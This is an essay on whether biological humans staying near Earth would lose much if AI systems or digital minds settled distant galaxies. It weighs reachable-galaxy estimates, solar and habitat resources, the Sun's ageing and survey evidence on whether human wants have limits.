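# Whether biological humans would want or need distant cosmic resources

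## The question and the argument it tests

Distant cosmic resources are the matter and energy outside the Solar System, especially in other galaxies. Biological humans are people with flesh-and-blood bodies, as opposed to minds that run on computers. Philosophers, forecasters and writers on artificial intelligence disagree about how much biological humans would lose if they stayed near Earth while other beings took those resources. Some think the loss would be slight, because a human life needs little and most of what people care about is near Earth. Others think control of distant space matters even to people who would never use its resources, because it affects their safety, who has the right to decide, and what their descendants can do.

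The settlers in this scenario are AI systems or digital minds (a digital mind could be an AI or a copy of a human brain running as software). People stay behind mainly because they are heavy and short-lived. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out how a civilisation could send a craft to every galaxy within range. Each craft carries a replicator, a machine that lands on an asteroid and builds copies of itself and whatever else its makers want. They assume a replicator weighs 30 grams, reasoning from seeds and acorns, which already build large structures from the materials around them, and they use 500 tons as an upper limit. They accept that a ship carrying human couples, life support and a factory could do the same job, but it would weigh thousands of tons, accelerate poorly and face many social problems on the way. Digital passengers are much easier to carry.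 They estimate that a gram of diamond could store roughly all the world's data plus the brains of everyone in Britain.

Time is the other obstacle. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) notes that a craft travelling between groups of galaxies has to survive for millions of years, which he thinks would be particularly difficult for biological humans. Very high speeds would shorten the trip for its passengers, but the launch energy and the danger from dust would grow in the same proportion. None of this makes the journey impossible for biological people. A probe might even grow humans from stored genetic data once it arrived, but they would be new people, and nobody on Earth would have made the trip.

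The scenario doesn't need many settlers either. The companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of advanced AI, argues in *Isn't this AI stuff just science fiction?* that a single spacefaring intelligence is enough, because it uses the materials at each star to build probes for the next ones. In the long run, most matter then ends up arranged to suit whoever harvested it.

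### How much lies within reach

Because the expansion of space is accelerating, some galaxies are too far away for anything sent from Earth today to ever reach. The galaxies that could still be reached make up the reachable universe, which Ord calls the affectable universe. He puts its edge at 16.5 billion light years, measured by where galaxies are now. It holds less than 5% of the galaxies that astronomers can see. Ord estimates the number of reachable galaxies from a published density of 0.0009 galaxies per cube a million light years on a side. This gives about 17.5 billion, which he rounds up to 20 billion because the density is uncertain. These figures assume the standard cosmological model, in which the acceleration never stops. Ord notes that a substantially different model would need a new analysis.

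Other writers put the number of reachable galaxies at about 4 billion. The forum essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* uses this figure, citing Armstrong and Sandberg. *Cosmic endowment*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, gives about 4 × 10²⁰ reachable stars, which is also 4 billion galaxies at 100 billion stars each. Armstrong and Sandberg's own figure is 4.13 billion, and it differs from Ord's for two reasons of about equal weight. First, Ord's radius is the distance light can cover, while their fastest probes start at 99% of light speed and then coast, gradually slowing as space expands. The probes therefore reach only about 13.3 billion light years, which roughly halves the volume. Second, they count only "bright" galaxies, at less than half of Ord's density. The two figures are compatible because they assume different speeds and count different sets of galaxies.

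With about 8.3 billion people alive, the division looks like this:

| What travels | Galaxies reached | Galaxies per living person |
|---|---|---|
| Light | about 20 billion | 2.4 |
| Probe launched at 99% of light speed, then coasting | 4.13 billion | 0.5 |
| Probe launched at 80%, then coasting | 762 million | 0.09 |
| Probe launched at 50%, then coasting | 116 million | 0.014 |
| Light that goes out and returns | about 2 billion | 0.24 |

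The difference between 2.4 and 0.5 galaxies per person hardly matters for the question of human wants, since half a galaxy still has some 50 billion stars. Travel speed matters more. At half the speed of light, about seventy people would have to share one galaxy, though each would still get more than a billion stars. The share falls much further if the settlers never leave the Milky Way, because an equal division then gives each person about twelve stars.

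The last row matters most to people on Earth. Ord notes that a traveller who goes past half the radius of the reachable universe can never come home, and no signal sent from there can reach Earth. Seven-eighths of the reachable volume lies beyond that distance, so nobody on Earth will ever receive material or news from travellers in that region.

There is little physical reason to hurry. About three of the 20 billion reachable galaxies become unreachable each year, so on Ord's figures a delay of a million years would lose about 0.02% of the total. If people lose distant space, it will be almost entirely because rivals went first or rules shut them out.

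### Use, share and say

People who stay behind could lose three different things, and much of the literature runs them together.

Use means benefiting from the resources themselves, by living among them, burning them as fuel, or receiving what others make there and send back. A share is a claim that its holder could keep, sell or leave to heirs. A say is a recognised role in deciding what happens to the resources, such as a vote or a veto. Exclusion means having neither a share nor a say.

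A person can have one of these without the others. In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, the blogger Scott Alexander tells anxious Silicon Valley readers that if a few oligarchs end up with everything, their worst case is owning a terraformed moon in a galaxy that belongs to Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. The moon's owner would have plenty to use but only a small share, and no say in how Amodei runs the galaxy.

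Biological people near Earth could make little use of very distant resources. They couldn't consume a galaxy nine billion light years away even if nobody else wanted it. Excluding them would therefore do little to reduce their use of it. They would mainly lose their share of it and their say in what happens to it.

A share of space could be worth having even to someone with no interest in space, provided that somebody will buy it. The epilogue of *AI 2040 Plan A*, a scenario of an AI transition that goes well, imagines people receiving claims on space that they can trade for assets on Earth. Someone indifferent to space who was excluded would then lose the price of a claim. Nobody knows how high that price would be. One commenter on the scenario doubts that there is enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority, if everybody starts with something like a ten-billionth of the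 total. A 2026 reply, *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on permanent inequality*, warns instead that sales could concentrate control in a few hands, as happened in the 1990s when ordinary Russians cheaply sold their vouchers in newly privatised companies. It proposes a ban on selling space claims. Under such a ban, a claim's value to someone with no interest in space would depend on what it could supply to Earth and how much influence it carried.

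The speed of light limits how much say people on Earth could have over distant galaxies. The research organisation Forethought observes in *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) that if an aggressor conquered an inhabited galaxy, its neighbours might not hear of it for millions of years, which makes punishment after the fact very hard. A vote cast on Earth about events in a distant galaxy would also arrive far too late. People would therefore have to exercise any meaningful say mostly before the probes leave, by setting rules for what the probes may do and equipping them to enforce those rules.

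### Needs, wants and limits

A need is something a person cannot live decently without, while a want is anything they would prefer to have. It is hard to think of a need that only another galaxy could meet. But someone might still want a distant galaxy left wild, free of suffering, or kept for their grandchildren, and being able to live without these things doesn't make the desire for them confused.

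Wants also differ in whether they can be satisfied. A preference is satiable if a finite amount of resources can satisfy it fully or almost fully. A person who wants a good house, a garden and a long healthy life, and would not know what to do with more, has satiable preferences. Diminishing marginal utility is a weaker property. It means that each further unit of resources adds less than the one before, but the gains can continue forever. Someone who gains a little from every doubling of their wealth has diminishing marginal utility but never reaches a point of having enough. A preference is linear if twice the resources are always twice as good.

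Writers easily move from claiming the weaker property to claiming the stronger. *If the stars were given out today*, a web essay, divides the stars of the reachable universe in proportion to present wealth. Even people worth less than $10,000 receive an average of about 3% of a Milky Way each, and the essay concludes that unsatisfied appetites are hard to imagine. That may well be true of appetites for houses and travel. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on permanent inequality* grants that luxuries bring steeply diminishing returns, but considers years of life instead. A thousand galaxies hold about a thousand times the usable energy of one, so they could sustain about a thousand times as many years of experience, and it isn't obvious that the later years are worth less. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* similarly objects that people who live very well on a tiny share of the cosmos could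 still never grow to match the strongest AIs, and that in the very distant future their supplies would run down sooner.

Both objections are strongest for minds that can turn energy directly into more thinking or more life. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* defines "the future of humanity" so that it need not include any biological humans. A person who intends to keep a human body and a human-sized mind can accept much of this reasoning and still doubt that it describes what they themselves would lose.

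### The low-cost argument

Alexander's post puts the view that exclusion is cheap in three words ("you'll be fine"). Spelled out, the reasoning has four premises:

1. Human wants are limited in amount.
2. They concern Earth and its surroundings.
3. Resources near Earth can meet them.
4. Exclusion from distant resources takes away nothing else of value.

Therefore exclusion costs biological people little.

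The conclusion is about the people who stay, not about whether the settlers would do anything good with the galaxies. A reader could accept it and still think the settlement would be a disaster or a triumph for other reasons.

Whether wants have a limit is partly an empirical question. Surveys of how much people would like to have and records of what the very rich spend are both relevant, but they cover amounts far below the scale of galaxies, so the question also requires formal models of preference. If the benefit of having more shrinks but never reaches zero, premise 1 is false as stated, though the argument may survive in a weaker form because the benefit can still be tiny. Positional goods are harder for the argument to accommodate. Their worth to their owner depends on having more or better than others, as in Alexander's joke about the man whose moon is 20% bigger than everyone else's,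 so the limit on wanting them moves whenever the neighbours get richer.

Premise 2 is needed separately because a person's wants could be few and require few resources, yet still be about something far away, such as the wish that no one be tortured in Andromeda. Energy from the Sun can't satisfy that wish. The useful evidence on this premise is about what people care about and whether they care less about things that are farther away.

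Premise 3 depends partly on physics and engineering questions about how much matter and energy lie near Earth, how many people they could support, at what standard of living, and for how long. It also assumes that biological people will keep these resources, but the abundance that makes the premise plausible also gives others a reason to seize them. According to Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, the energy in the Solar System is something like a billion times that of the sunlight falling on Earth, and a country or company that grabbed it first could outgrow and dominate everyone else.

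Security is the first of the main challenges to premise 4. Forethought's case is about the Solar System. Whether control of distant galaxies adds to the danger is a separate question, since an attack from one would take millions of years to arrive. Some writers think people on Earth would have little protection either way. Simon Lermen, in *On owning galaxies* (2026), rejects the assumption that property rights would survive the arrival of superintelligent AI. Alexander replied that they might if the AIs keep following the specifications their makers write, because the old economic order could then carry over. If Lermen is right, a share in a galaxy is worth nothing, and land on Earth may be no more secure.

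Even if the settlers are kind and people on Earth live very well, the settlement might not be legitimate. People on Earth might still be subject to domination, which means being under another's power to interfere at will, whether or not that power is ever used. They might also object that nobody consulted them about how to use nearly everything there is. Evidence about consumption can't settle that complaint, which is a matter for law and political philosophy.

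The remaining difficulty is descendants. People who are content with Earth may lose nothing they want by giving up the galaxies, but giving them up permanently also binds their great-grandchildren, who may want more and may not all choose to stay biological.

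## Physical estimates of how much biological people could use

Whether resources near Earth can meet people's wants, as the third premise of the low-cost argument holds, is largely a matter of arithmetic.

### Energy

With enough energy, people can make or fetch almost anything else they need, including clean water, metals and food. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* puts the world's energy supply in 2025 at 600 exajoules (an exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules). Averaged over the year, that is 1.9 × 10¹³ watts, or 2.3 kilowatts per person. The total covers only traded fuels, so it excludes firewood that people gather themselves. A diet of 3,000 calories a day supplies about 145 watts, so the average person uses about sixteen times the energy in their food. The average per person is 8.6 kilowatts in the United States, nearly 24 in Iceland and less than 0.4 in Bangladesh.

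Harry (2026), in *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun*, gives the sunlight reaching Earth as 173,000 terawatts, or 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts. The Sun's whole output follows by geometry. Sunlight spreads over a sphere whose radius is the distance from the Sun to Earth, about 150 million kilometres, and Earth blocks only a disc 6,371 kilometres in radius. It catches about one part in 2.2 billion, so the Sun must emit about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. For 8.3 billion people, this gives:

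| Source | Total power (watts) | Per person |
|---|---|---|
| World energy use, 2025 | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 2.3 kilowatts |
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 21 megawatts |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 4.6 × 10¹⁶ watts |

One person's share of the Sun would be about 2,400 times what the entire world uses now.

Heat limits how much energy people could use on Earth, because nearly all the energy they use ends up as heat. *The Colonization of Space* (O'Neill, 1974) allows 120 kilowatts per person in its space habitats, roughly ten times what the most industrialised regions used at the time. Ten billion people using that much on Earth would release 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts. If the energy came from fusion reactors or from space, it would add about 1% to the heat that Earth absorbs from the Sun. A planet's temperature rises with the fourth root of the heat it has to shed, so Earth would warm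 by roughly 0.6 °C before any feedbacks. Solar panels on the ground would add much less heat, since most of the sunlight they use would have turned into heat anyway. People could therefore live on Earth using about fifty times today's average energy per person, with real but moderate warming. Anything far beyond that would have to happen off the planet, though still well inside the Solar System.

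### Room to live

Earth has about 149 million square kilometres of land, including Antarctica and the deserts, or 1.8 hectares per person. Other planets would add little that people could live on without enormous effort. O'Neill proposed building land from asteroids instead of settling planets.

O'Neill's full-size habitat has two main cylinders, each 32 kilometres long and 6.4 kilometres across. They turn about once every two minutes, which presses people against the inside surface as firmly as gravity does on Earth. Strips of land alternate with strips of window, and mirrors outside open and close to make day and night. People farm in a ring of smaller cylinders. The two main cylinders spin in opposite directions so that the pair can keep facing the Sun without burning fuel. O'Neill based his structural calculations on ordinary steel cable of the kind suspension bridges used in the 1920s.

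One of O'Neill's space habitats would take 1.4 × 10⁹ cubic metres of material. He estimated that the asteroid belt contains 4 × 10¹⁷ cubic metres, enough for about 290 million habitats. He concluded that the belt could house 20,000 times the 1974 world population of 3.9 billion, which is 78 trillion people, or about 270,000 per habitat. Each habitat could hold up to 20 million people and still grow its own food.

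The figure of 20,000 refers to people, and O'Neill's figures for land vary. At the density he proposed for the long run, 1.43 people per hectare, 78 trillion people would need about 3,700 times Earth's land. In an interview with Stewart Brand, he recalled a first estimate of more than a thousand times Earth's land. In testimony that the National Space Society reproduces, he said that a few large asteroids would be enough for more than ten thousand times Earth's land. Even the lowest estimate would give each person now alive 18 square kilometres.

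Building material would run out long before sunlight. At 120 kilowatts each, 78 trillion people would use about one part in 40 million of what the Sun emits.

O'Neill's timetable deserves much less trust than his resource estimates. He thought the first colony, with 10,000 inhabitants, could be ready in 1988 for about $31 billion in 1972 dollars, and nobody has yet built anything like it. His estimates show that the Solar System has enough matter and light for such colonies, but not whether people can keep a closed ecosystem healthy inside a steel cylinder for centuries.

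### Growth that never stops

The figures above are fixed, but human energy use has grown. From 2015 to 2025 the world's energy supply grew by 1.4% a year, and supply per person by 0.4%, according to the Energy Institute. Energy use that grows at a steady percentage rate eventually exceeds any fixed supply. The time this takes is the logarithm of the ratio of supply to present use, divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor. The Sun's output is 2 × 10¹³ times present use, so use growing at 1% a year would reach it in 30.6 divided by 0.00995, or about 3,100 years.

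| Growth per year | Years until use equals sunlight on Earth | Years until it equals the Sun's output | Years until it equals 4 × 10²⁰ Suns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 2,300 | 7,700 | 19,600 |
| 1% | 900 | 3,100 | 7,800 |
| 1.4% | 660 | 2,200 | 5,600 |
| 2% | 460 | 1,500 | 3,900 |

The last column uses Arbital's count of reachable stars, generously assumes that each produces as much energy as the Sun, and ignores travel time. Even so, going from one star to all of them would sustain 1% annual growth in energy use for less than 5,000 extra years, so that growth would have to end with or without the other galaxies.

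O'Neill's estimates show how easy it is to underrate the effect of population growth. He estimated that at the growth rate of his day, 1.98% a year, people would fill the asteroid belt in about 500 years, and that the moons of the outer planets would last another 500. In Harry's inventory of the Solar System, those moons have about 265 times the mass of the belt, which would last less than 300 years at that growth rate.

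Travel time limits growth even more tightly. If people spread out from the Sun at the speed of light, which nothing can exceed, then after *t* years they will have reached everything within *t* light years. That volume grows as *t*³, so its yearly growth rate is 3/*t*, which is 1% after 300 years and 0.1% after 3,000. Demand that grows at 1% a year would need a hundred billion Suns about 2,500 years after it outgrew the first. By then light would have travelled only a fortieth of the way across the Milky Way.

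Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, use this limit to argue that exponential economic growth has to end. Growth of 2% a year would multiply the world economy by 10⁸⁶⁰ in 100,000 years, about the time it would take to settle the Milky Way. They grant that the economy isn't the same thing as its raw materials, since people can keep arranging the same matter into better forms. They therefore calculate the yearly return that would turn everything humanity can now invest into an extremely rich galaxy over the same period. The return would be 0.075% if the whole galaxy became plutonium valued at 2007 prices, and 0.08% if it became 4 × 10⁴⁰ people who needed neither air nor food and each produced a million dollars' worth of goods a year. Even if each person produced 10¹⁰⁰ dollars' worth a year, the return would be only 0.3%.

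Their starting figure of $50 quadrillion is ten times too high, since an income of $100 trillion a year discounted at 2% is worth $5 quadrillion. But over 100,000 years, a factor of ten changes the annual return by only about 0.002 percentage points, so the conclusion still holds.

They go on to claim that value of every kind is finite, unless physics is badly wrong. A limited amount of matter can take only a limited number of arrangements, and a physical brain can make only a limited number of distinctions between them. The obvious objection is that people treat some things as infinitely better than others. Someone may hold that no number of bananas would make up for losing their life. Sandberg and Manheim reply that finite numbers can represent even this preference. If the universe has room for at most *M* of any good, give the least good a weight of 1, the next *M* + 1, and the best (*M*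 + 1)². No quantity of the lesser goods can then outweigh a single unit of the best. (They print *M*² + 1 for the top weight, which is slightly too small.)

This is a good argument against infinite value, but we can learn very little from it about how much biological people need. The ceiling is so high that someone could be far below it whether they had lost nearly everything or were perfectly content with very little. They also make a more relevant point, that the economist's usual assumption that people always prefer more "will obviously fall apart at some point", and give blueberries as their example. We can't use physics to determine whether human wants in general behave like a want for blueberries.

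### Whether people will keep growing in number

Growth in total use comes from more people or from more use per person, and the two have different prospects.

O'Neill called his 1.98% growth rate a worst case, and actual growth has been slower. That rate would have produced 10.6 billion people by 2025, while the Energy Institute's figures imply about 8.2 billion. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) gives an 80% probability that the world's population will peak this century, up from around 30% a decade earlier. *Global population to peak this century*, a summary by the sustainable development institute IISD, gives the projected peak as about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, falling to 10.2 billion by 2100. Women now have 2.3 children on average, down from 3.3 in 1990. The average is below 2.1, roughly what a population needs to replace itself, in more than half of all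 countries.

The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect world population to peak much sooner, in 2056, and say that world fertility is already below replacement, as reported by Aris (2026) in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*.

If these trends lasted, people would never come close to filling the Solar System. But the UN's projections stop at 2100, while the growth table covers thousands of years, and even slow growth matters over such periods. At 0.1% a year, today's population would reach O'Neill's 78 trillion in about 9,000 years. Groups that have large families could also come to make up most of the population if their children did the same. Because fertility is low, growth would depend on what future people choose, so the case for needing distant space can't simply assume it.

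Energy use per person has levelled off in many rich places. Between 2015 and 2025, energy supply per person fell by 0.4% a year in the United States and 1.3% a year in the European Union, while it rose by 3.1% a year in China. The falls may be partly due to rich countries importing energy-intensive goods and partly due to more efficient machines, so they don't prove that rich people have all the energy they want. In 2025 the American figure rose by 1.7%. The Energy Institute links the country's faster growth in electricity generation to electrification and data centres, though demand from data centres may reflect the energy needs of computers more than those of human bodies.

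### The ageing Sun

Even a small population with modest habits would be threatened by the brightening of the Sun, which no restraint can prevent. *Astronomical engineering* (Korycansky, Laughlin and Adams, 2001) cites models in which the Sun is 11% brighter in 1.1 billion years, enough to do catastrophic damage to life on Earth's surface. In 3.5 billion years it is 40% brighter, and the oceans and everything in them are probably gone. Harry also gives surface life about a billion years, although in his simulation Earth stays inside the Sun's habitable zone for 1.7 billion.

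A shade is the simplest remedy. An object about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth, on the line to the Sun, can keep pace with Earth as both orbit the Sun. Harry's formula gives a disc there a radius of about 7,000 kilometres if it is to hide today's Sun completely. Offsetting an 11% increase in sunlight means blocking only a tenth of the light, which takes about 15 million square kilometres of shade, somewhat less than the area of Russia. Shading Earth from a red giant is far harder, because late in its life the Sun will swell to around two hundred times its present size. Harry's shade for that period hangs from a tether with a mass of 6 × 10¹⁸ kilograms, and he admits that if it failed, everything alive on Earth would die within hours.

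Korycansky and his colleagues describe a way to move Earth instead. They start with an icy body about 100 kilometres across, on a long orbit that takes it hundreds of times farther from the Sun than Earth is. On its way in, the body passes just in front of Earth and pulls the planet forward, transferring some of its orbital energy to Earth. On its way out, it passes Jupiter and regains that energy from the larger planet. Each pass widens Earth's orbit very slightly. About a million passes, one every 6,000 years, would move Earth to one and a half times its present distance from the Sun. At that distance, Earth would receive as much sunlight as it does today once the Sun is 2.2 times as bright, 6.3 billion years from now.

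The steering takes roughly 10²³ joules per pass. Averaged over 6,000 years, this is about half a terawatt, less than 3% of the power the world uses now. The researchers call the general problem "almost alarmingly feasible", and the alarm is justified because a single mistake could drop a 100-kilometre object on Earth and sterilise it down to the bacteria. The Moon would probably drift away unless some of the passes moved it too, and shifting Earth and Jupiter could upset other orbits. The scheme would also have to be kept running for billions of years.

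A third possibility is to slow the Sun's aging by star lifting. A swarm of mirrors focuses sunlight onto a patch of the Sun's surface until gas boils off into space. The Sun, now lighter, burns more slowly. Harry simulated removing 13% of the Sun's mass over 5.1 billion years. The removal would take about 1% of the Sun's output, and Earth would stay in the habitable zone for 9.2 billion years.

People in O'Neill's habitats could let the habitats drift outward as the Sun brightened, which would be easier than moving a planet.

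After the Sun dies, people would need another source of energy. Harry proposes putting floating fusion reactors in the gas giants and beaming their energy to Earth as artificial sunlight. He estimates that those planets hold 4.9 × 10⁴⁰ joules of fuel, enough to light the whole Earth as the Sun does now for 9.1 × 10¹⁵ years. He extends this to more than 10³¹ years by having Jupiter collect gas from interstellar space. The extension is shaky because he assumes 300 kilograms of fuel a second, while his own energy figures imply that replacing Earth's sunlight would take about 1,300. The gas also comes from outside the Solar System, so people could be excluded from using it.

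None of these projects is close to being possible today, but people have about a billion years to choose one. If they all failed, people would have to leave for another star. Harry doubts that a large population could make the trip. A small group might, but it would be hard, since a ship carrying human couples would weigh thousands of tons by Armstrong and Sandberg's estimate. Excluding biological people from everything outside the Solar System would deny them the nearest stars as well as the farthest galaxies. A right to settle one nearby star could therefore be worth a great deal to them as insurance, even if they had no use for the other hundred billion in the Milky Way.

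### Very long lives

If medicine ended ageing and people wanted to live for as long as physics allowed, their yearly needs would stay the same but continue for much longer. The total stock of fuel would then matter more than the Sun's power output.

A reasonable estimate of the energy people might draw from the Sun is about 10⁴⁴ joules. Fusing a kilogram of hydrogen into helium releases about 6.3 × 10¹⁴ joules, so this would take 1.6 × 10²⁹ kilograms of hydrogen, around 8% of the Sun's mass. The gas that Harry's star lifting removes would contain enough. Eight billion people using 10 kilowatts each, a little more than Americans use now, would need 8 × 10¹³ watts. The fuel would last them about 4 × 10²² years, compared with the universe's current age of 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years. The fuel in the gas giants alone would last 2 × 10¹⁹ years.

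All this depends on storing the hydrogen and burning it slowly. No existing reactor can burn ordinary hydrogen, and nobody knows how to maintain a fuel store or a society for 10²² years. Still, the Sun gives off enough energy each second to supply those eight billion people for 150,000 years, and nearly all of it escapes into space. Biological people would gain more from learning to save the energy of one star than from acquiring a great many others that burn just as wastefully.

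Long lives might also bring back population growth, because deaths would no longer offset births. The amount of growth would depend on the birth rate. If women have 1.5 children each, every generation is three-quarters the size of the one before, so even if no one ever died, the total population would never exceed four times the size of the first generation. With two children each, the population would grow by the same number of people every generation. That is far slower than exponential growth, though over a long enough time it too would fill the Solar System. At today's 2.3, each generation is 15% larger than the last. With thirty years between generations, the population would eventually grow by nearly 0.5% a year, and the growth table would apply again.

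Distant resources would help people who want to live as long as possible. If each of the 4 × 10²⁰ reachable stars yielded as much fuel as the Sun, the same eight billion people could live for about 10⁴³ years instead of 10²². People who stayed near Earth could collect only a small part of that fuel, because most of those stars are too far away for anything sent there to return, and hauling hydrogen from the rest would use up fuel and time. To benefit fully, people would have to move closer to the fuel.

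On these assumptions, biological people need one star, and perhaps another if the engineering fails when the Sun grows old. They might need a few more if their population or consumption outgrew the Sun before levelling off, but at 1% growth a year their needs would double every seventy years, so they would need thousands of stars not long after needing a second. They would need galaxies only if their lives lasted longer than about 10²² years or their growth never stopped, and even the whole reachable universe couldn't sustain endless growth.

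## Surveys and spending data on whether human wants have a limit

Whether one star is enough for biological people depends largely on whether their wants stop growing. The evidence comes from surveys of what people want and studies of people who already have far more than most.

### How much money people say they want

For *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, Bain and Bongiorno (2022) asked 7,860 people how much money they would want in their absolutely ideal life. Their 42 samples came from 33 countries on six continents. Participants chose which of eight imaginary lotteries to enter, with prizes from $10,000 to $100 billion (Reynolds, 2022, *Most of us don't have a desire for unlimited wealth*). In 86% of the countries, most people thought they could have their ideal life with $10 million or less, and in some countries $1 million or less was enough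 for most.

Few people chose the smallest prizes. The answers peaked between $1 million and $10 million and then fell away, so that only a small number chose $1 billion. At $100 billion the numbers jumped again. Bain and Bongiorno count everyone who chose that prize as having unlimited wants, because they took as much money as they could get. The share varied a great deal between countries:

| Country | Share choosing $100 billion |
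|---|---|
| Indonesia (highest of all) | 39% |
| United States | 32% |
| Russia | 11% |
| China (lowest of all) | 8% |

If people's wants simply varied in size, $100 billion should have attracted even fewer people than $1 billion. The second peak suggests that some people didn't have an amount in mind and just picked the most. They were a minority in every country and less than a quarter of the whole sample, according to Bain, in *Is modern economics built on a lie?*

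Choosing the top prize of $100 billion does not show that someone's wants are unlimited, since some of the people who chose it might have been content with that amount. Bain says that $100 billion would have made someone the richest person in the world at the time of the survey. By the time the results came out, the richest person had more than $200 billion, according to the University of Exeter's *Who wants to be a billionaire?*

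People who chose $10 million said it would give them an ideal life, which doesn't mean they would turn down a second $10 million. The survey is good evidence that most people can imagine a life they would be happy with and that this life has a limited price. It is much weaker evidence about whether they would value anything above that price a little or not at all.

People with unlimited wants tended to be younger, live in cities, and value power, success and independence. They were also more common in countries that put the group before the individual and accept large differences in power. Reynolds reports that they were more likely to say they would spend the money on social problems, although most would still have spent it on themselves. Gender, class, education and politics made no difference.

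Bain and Bongiorno also found no link between unlimited wants and a country's economic development. If people's wants always grew to match what they could afford, unlimited wants should be more common in rich countries. But the gap between rich and poor countries today is tiny compared with the gap between either and a civilisation that uses whole stars, so this result is limited evidence about what people in such a civilisation would want.

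### Whether new wants replace old ones

Someone who has everything they want today may want something new next year. Economists who responded to the 2022 survey told Bain and Bongiorno that they had missed evidence of this in work by the economist Richard Easterlin. He used surveys of Americans from 1975 to 1991 that listed ten goods, including a second car, a vacation home and travel, and asked people which they had and which they wanted. In his analysis, people wanted about two more of the goods than they owned, and this gap stayed the same as their incomes rose.

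Bain and Bongiorno (2024), in *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, reanalyzed the surveys Easterlin had used. Bain says that Easterlin used selected groups of respondents and sometimes used education as a stand-in for income, even though people had reported their incomes. Among all 11,865 respondents, about a third had no unfulfilled wants, and people with higher incomes had fewer unfulfilled wants on average.

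The link with income is weaker evidence than it seems, because the list of ten goods is fixed. A person who already owns nine of them can lack at most one, so rich people look satisfied even if they now want things that aren't on the list, such as yachts. The surveys also included broader questions that avoid this problem, and only about half of people said they wanted a lot of money or a job that paid much more than average.

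Bain describes three objections from the economists who reviewed the work. The first was that insatiable wants are a founding principle of economics, so anyone who denies them needs very strong evidence. He replies that nobody has shown him strong evidence for the principle. The second was that ten goods don't cover everything people might want. That is true, but it applies equally to Easterlin. The third came from the chief editor of one journal, who rejected the paper, saying that hardly any economists literally believe people can never have enough. Bain concludes that the textbooks are lying to students. A more charitable explanation is that economists mostly study people with ordinary budgets, and assuming that such people want more than they can afford does little harm. If so, the assumption was never meant to cover someone who owns a star, and neither side can infer much from it about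 whether people would want galaxies.

The reanalysis also shows that the share of Americans who wanted wealth rose between the 1970s and the 1990s. Bain links this to cuts in public services, which left people to rely more on their own money. Whatever the cause, if wants can shift noticeably within sixteen years, present wants are a poor guide to what people will want in a thousand years.

### Whether more money keeps helping

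People can say they want no more and still benefit from getting more, so research on income and happiness measures something different from surveys about people's ideal lives.

In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that Americans' day-to-day happiness rose with income up to about $75,000 a year, but no further. Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, found no such limit. He prompted 33,391 employed Americans on their phones, typically three times a day for several weeks, to rate how they felt at that moment from "very bad" to "very good". Average happiness rose in line with the logarithm of income, well beyond $200,000, so each doubling of income, whether from $50,000 to $100,000 or from $100,000 to $200,000, went with about the same gain.

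The two men then worked together to find out why they disagreed, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as a go-between. In *Income and emotional well-being* (2023), Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers analyzed Killingsworth's data separately for people at different levels of happiness. Among the least happy 15 to 20%, happiness rose with income up to $100,000 and then barely changed. The researchers suggest that the remaining misery comes from causes such as bereavement and depression, which money does little to relieve. In the middle of the range, happiness kept rising at about the same rate. Among the happiest 30%, it rose faster above $100,000 than below it.

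They traced the earlier result to Kahneman and Deaton's questions, which were about whether people had felt happy, sad or worried the day before. Most people on high incomes gave the happiest possible answers, so the questions could detect unhappiness but couldn't distinguish fairly happy people from very happy ones. Similarly, a dementia test that nearly every healthy person passes can't rank healthy people by intelligence.

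The $100,000 threshold is less certain than the rest. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, points out that the three researchers took it from the 2010 work instead of estimating it, and that their method allows happiness to jump suddenly at that income. Estimating the threshold from the data suggests that happiness levels off between $175,000 and $250,000. Killingsworth disagrees. He says in a Nautilus interview, *Does more money make us happier?*, that he has good data up to about $500,000 a year and that happiness is still rising there.

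Other research mostly supports the view that each extra dollar adds less well-being but still adds some. Stevenson and Wolfers (2013), in *Subjective Well-Being and Income*, compared rich and poor countries, as well as rich and poor people within a country, and concluded that "if there is a satiation point, we are yet to reach it." *Machine learning in the prediction of human wellbeing* used algorithms that can fit a curve of any shape to survey data, and the results followed the same logarithmic pattern. *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness*, however, cites work on American time-use diaries and a long-running German survey that found no relationship between income and daily happiness.

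Even where happiness rises with income, the relationship is weak. In Killingsworth's phone data, the typical person in a household earning $250,000 scored only about five points higher on a 100-point scale than the typical person in a household earning $15,000. Kahneman and Deaton found that a fourfold difference in income mattered about as much as whether it was a weekend, and less than a third as much as having a headache.

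The gaps look bigger when people judge their lives as a whole. Killingsworth (2024), in *Money and Happiness*, compared 33,269 Americans with two wealthy groups from older studies, 2,129 millionaires and 49 people from the Forbes list of the richest Americans. People with low incomes rated their life satisfaction just above 4 out of 7, while the wealthy groups came close to 6, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine. The gap between the wealthy and people earning $70,000 to $80,000 was nearly three times the gap between those middle earners and people with low incomes.

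This comparison has problems. The 49 people came from the 1983 Forbes list. The 2,129 millionaires lived in 17 countries, and only a quarter of them were American. Seven in ten were men, most were middle-aged or older, and many were married or retired, which also went with higher satisfaction. Traits other than wealth could therefore explain some of the gap. Satisfied people may also be better at making money. Killingsworth says his results don't show that money causes happiness.

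He also told Nautilus that about 75% of the link between income and happiness comes from having more control over one's own life. His newest work, *Higher Earners Are Happier, But Not At Work* (2025), fits this explanation. He found that high earners' advantage disappears during working hours, when they presumably have less freedom to do as they like. If money helps mainly by giving people control, a distant galaxy would add little for someone near Earth who already has it. Losing control near home would be a serious loss, however much that person could still consume.

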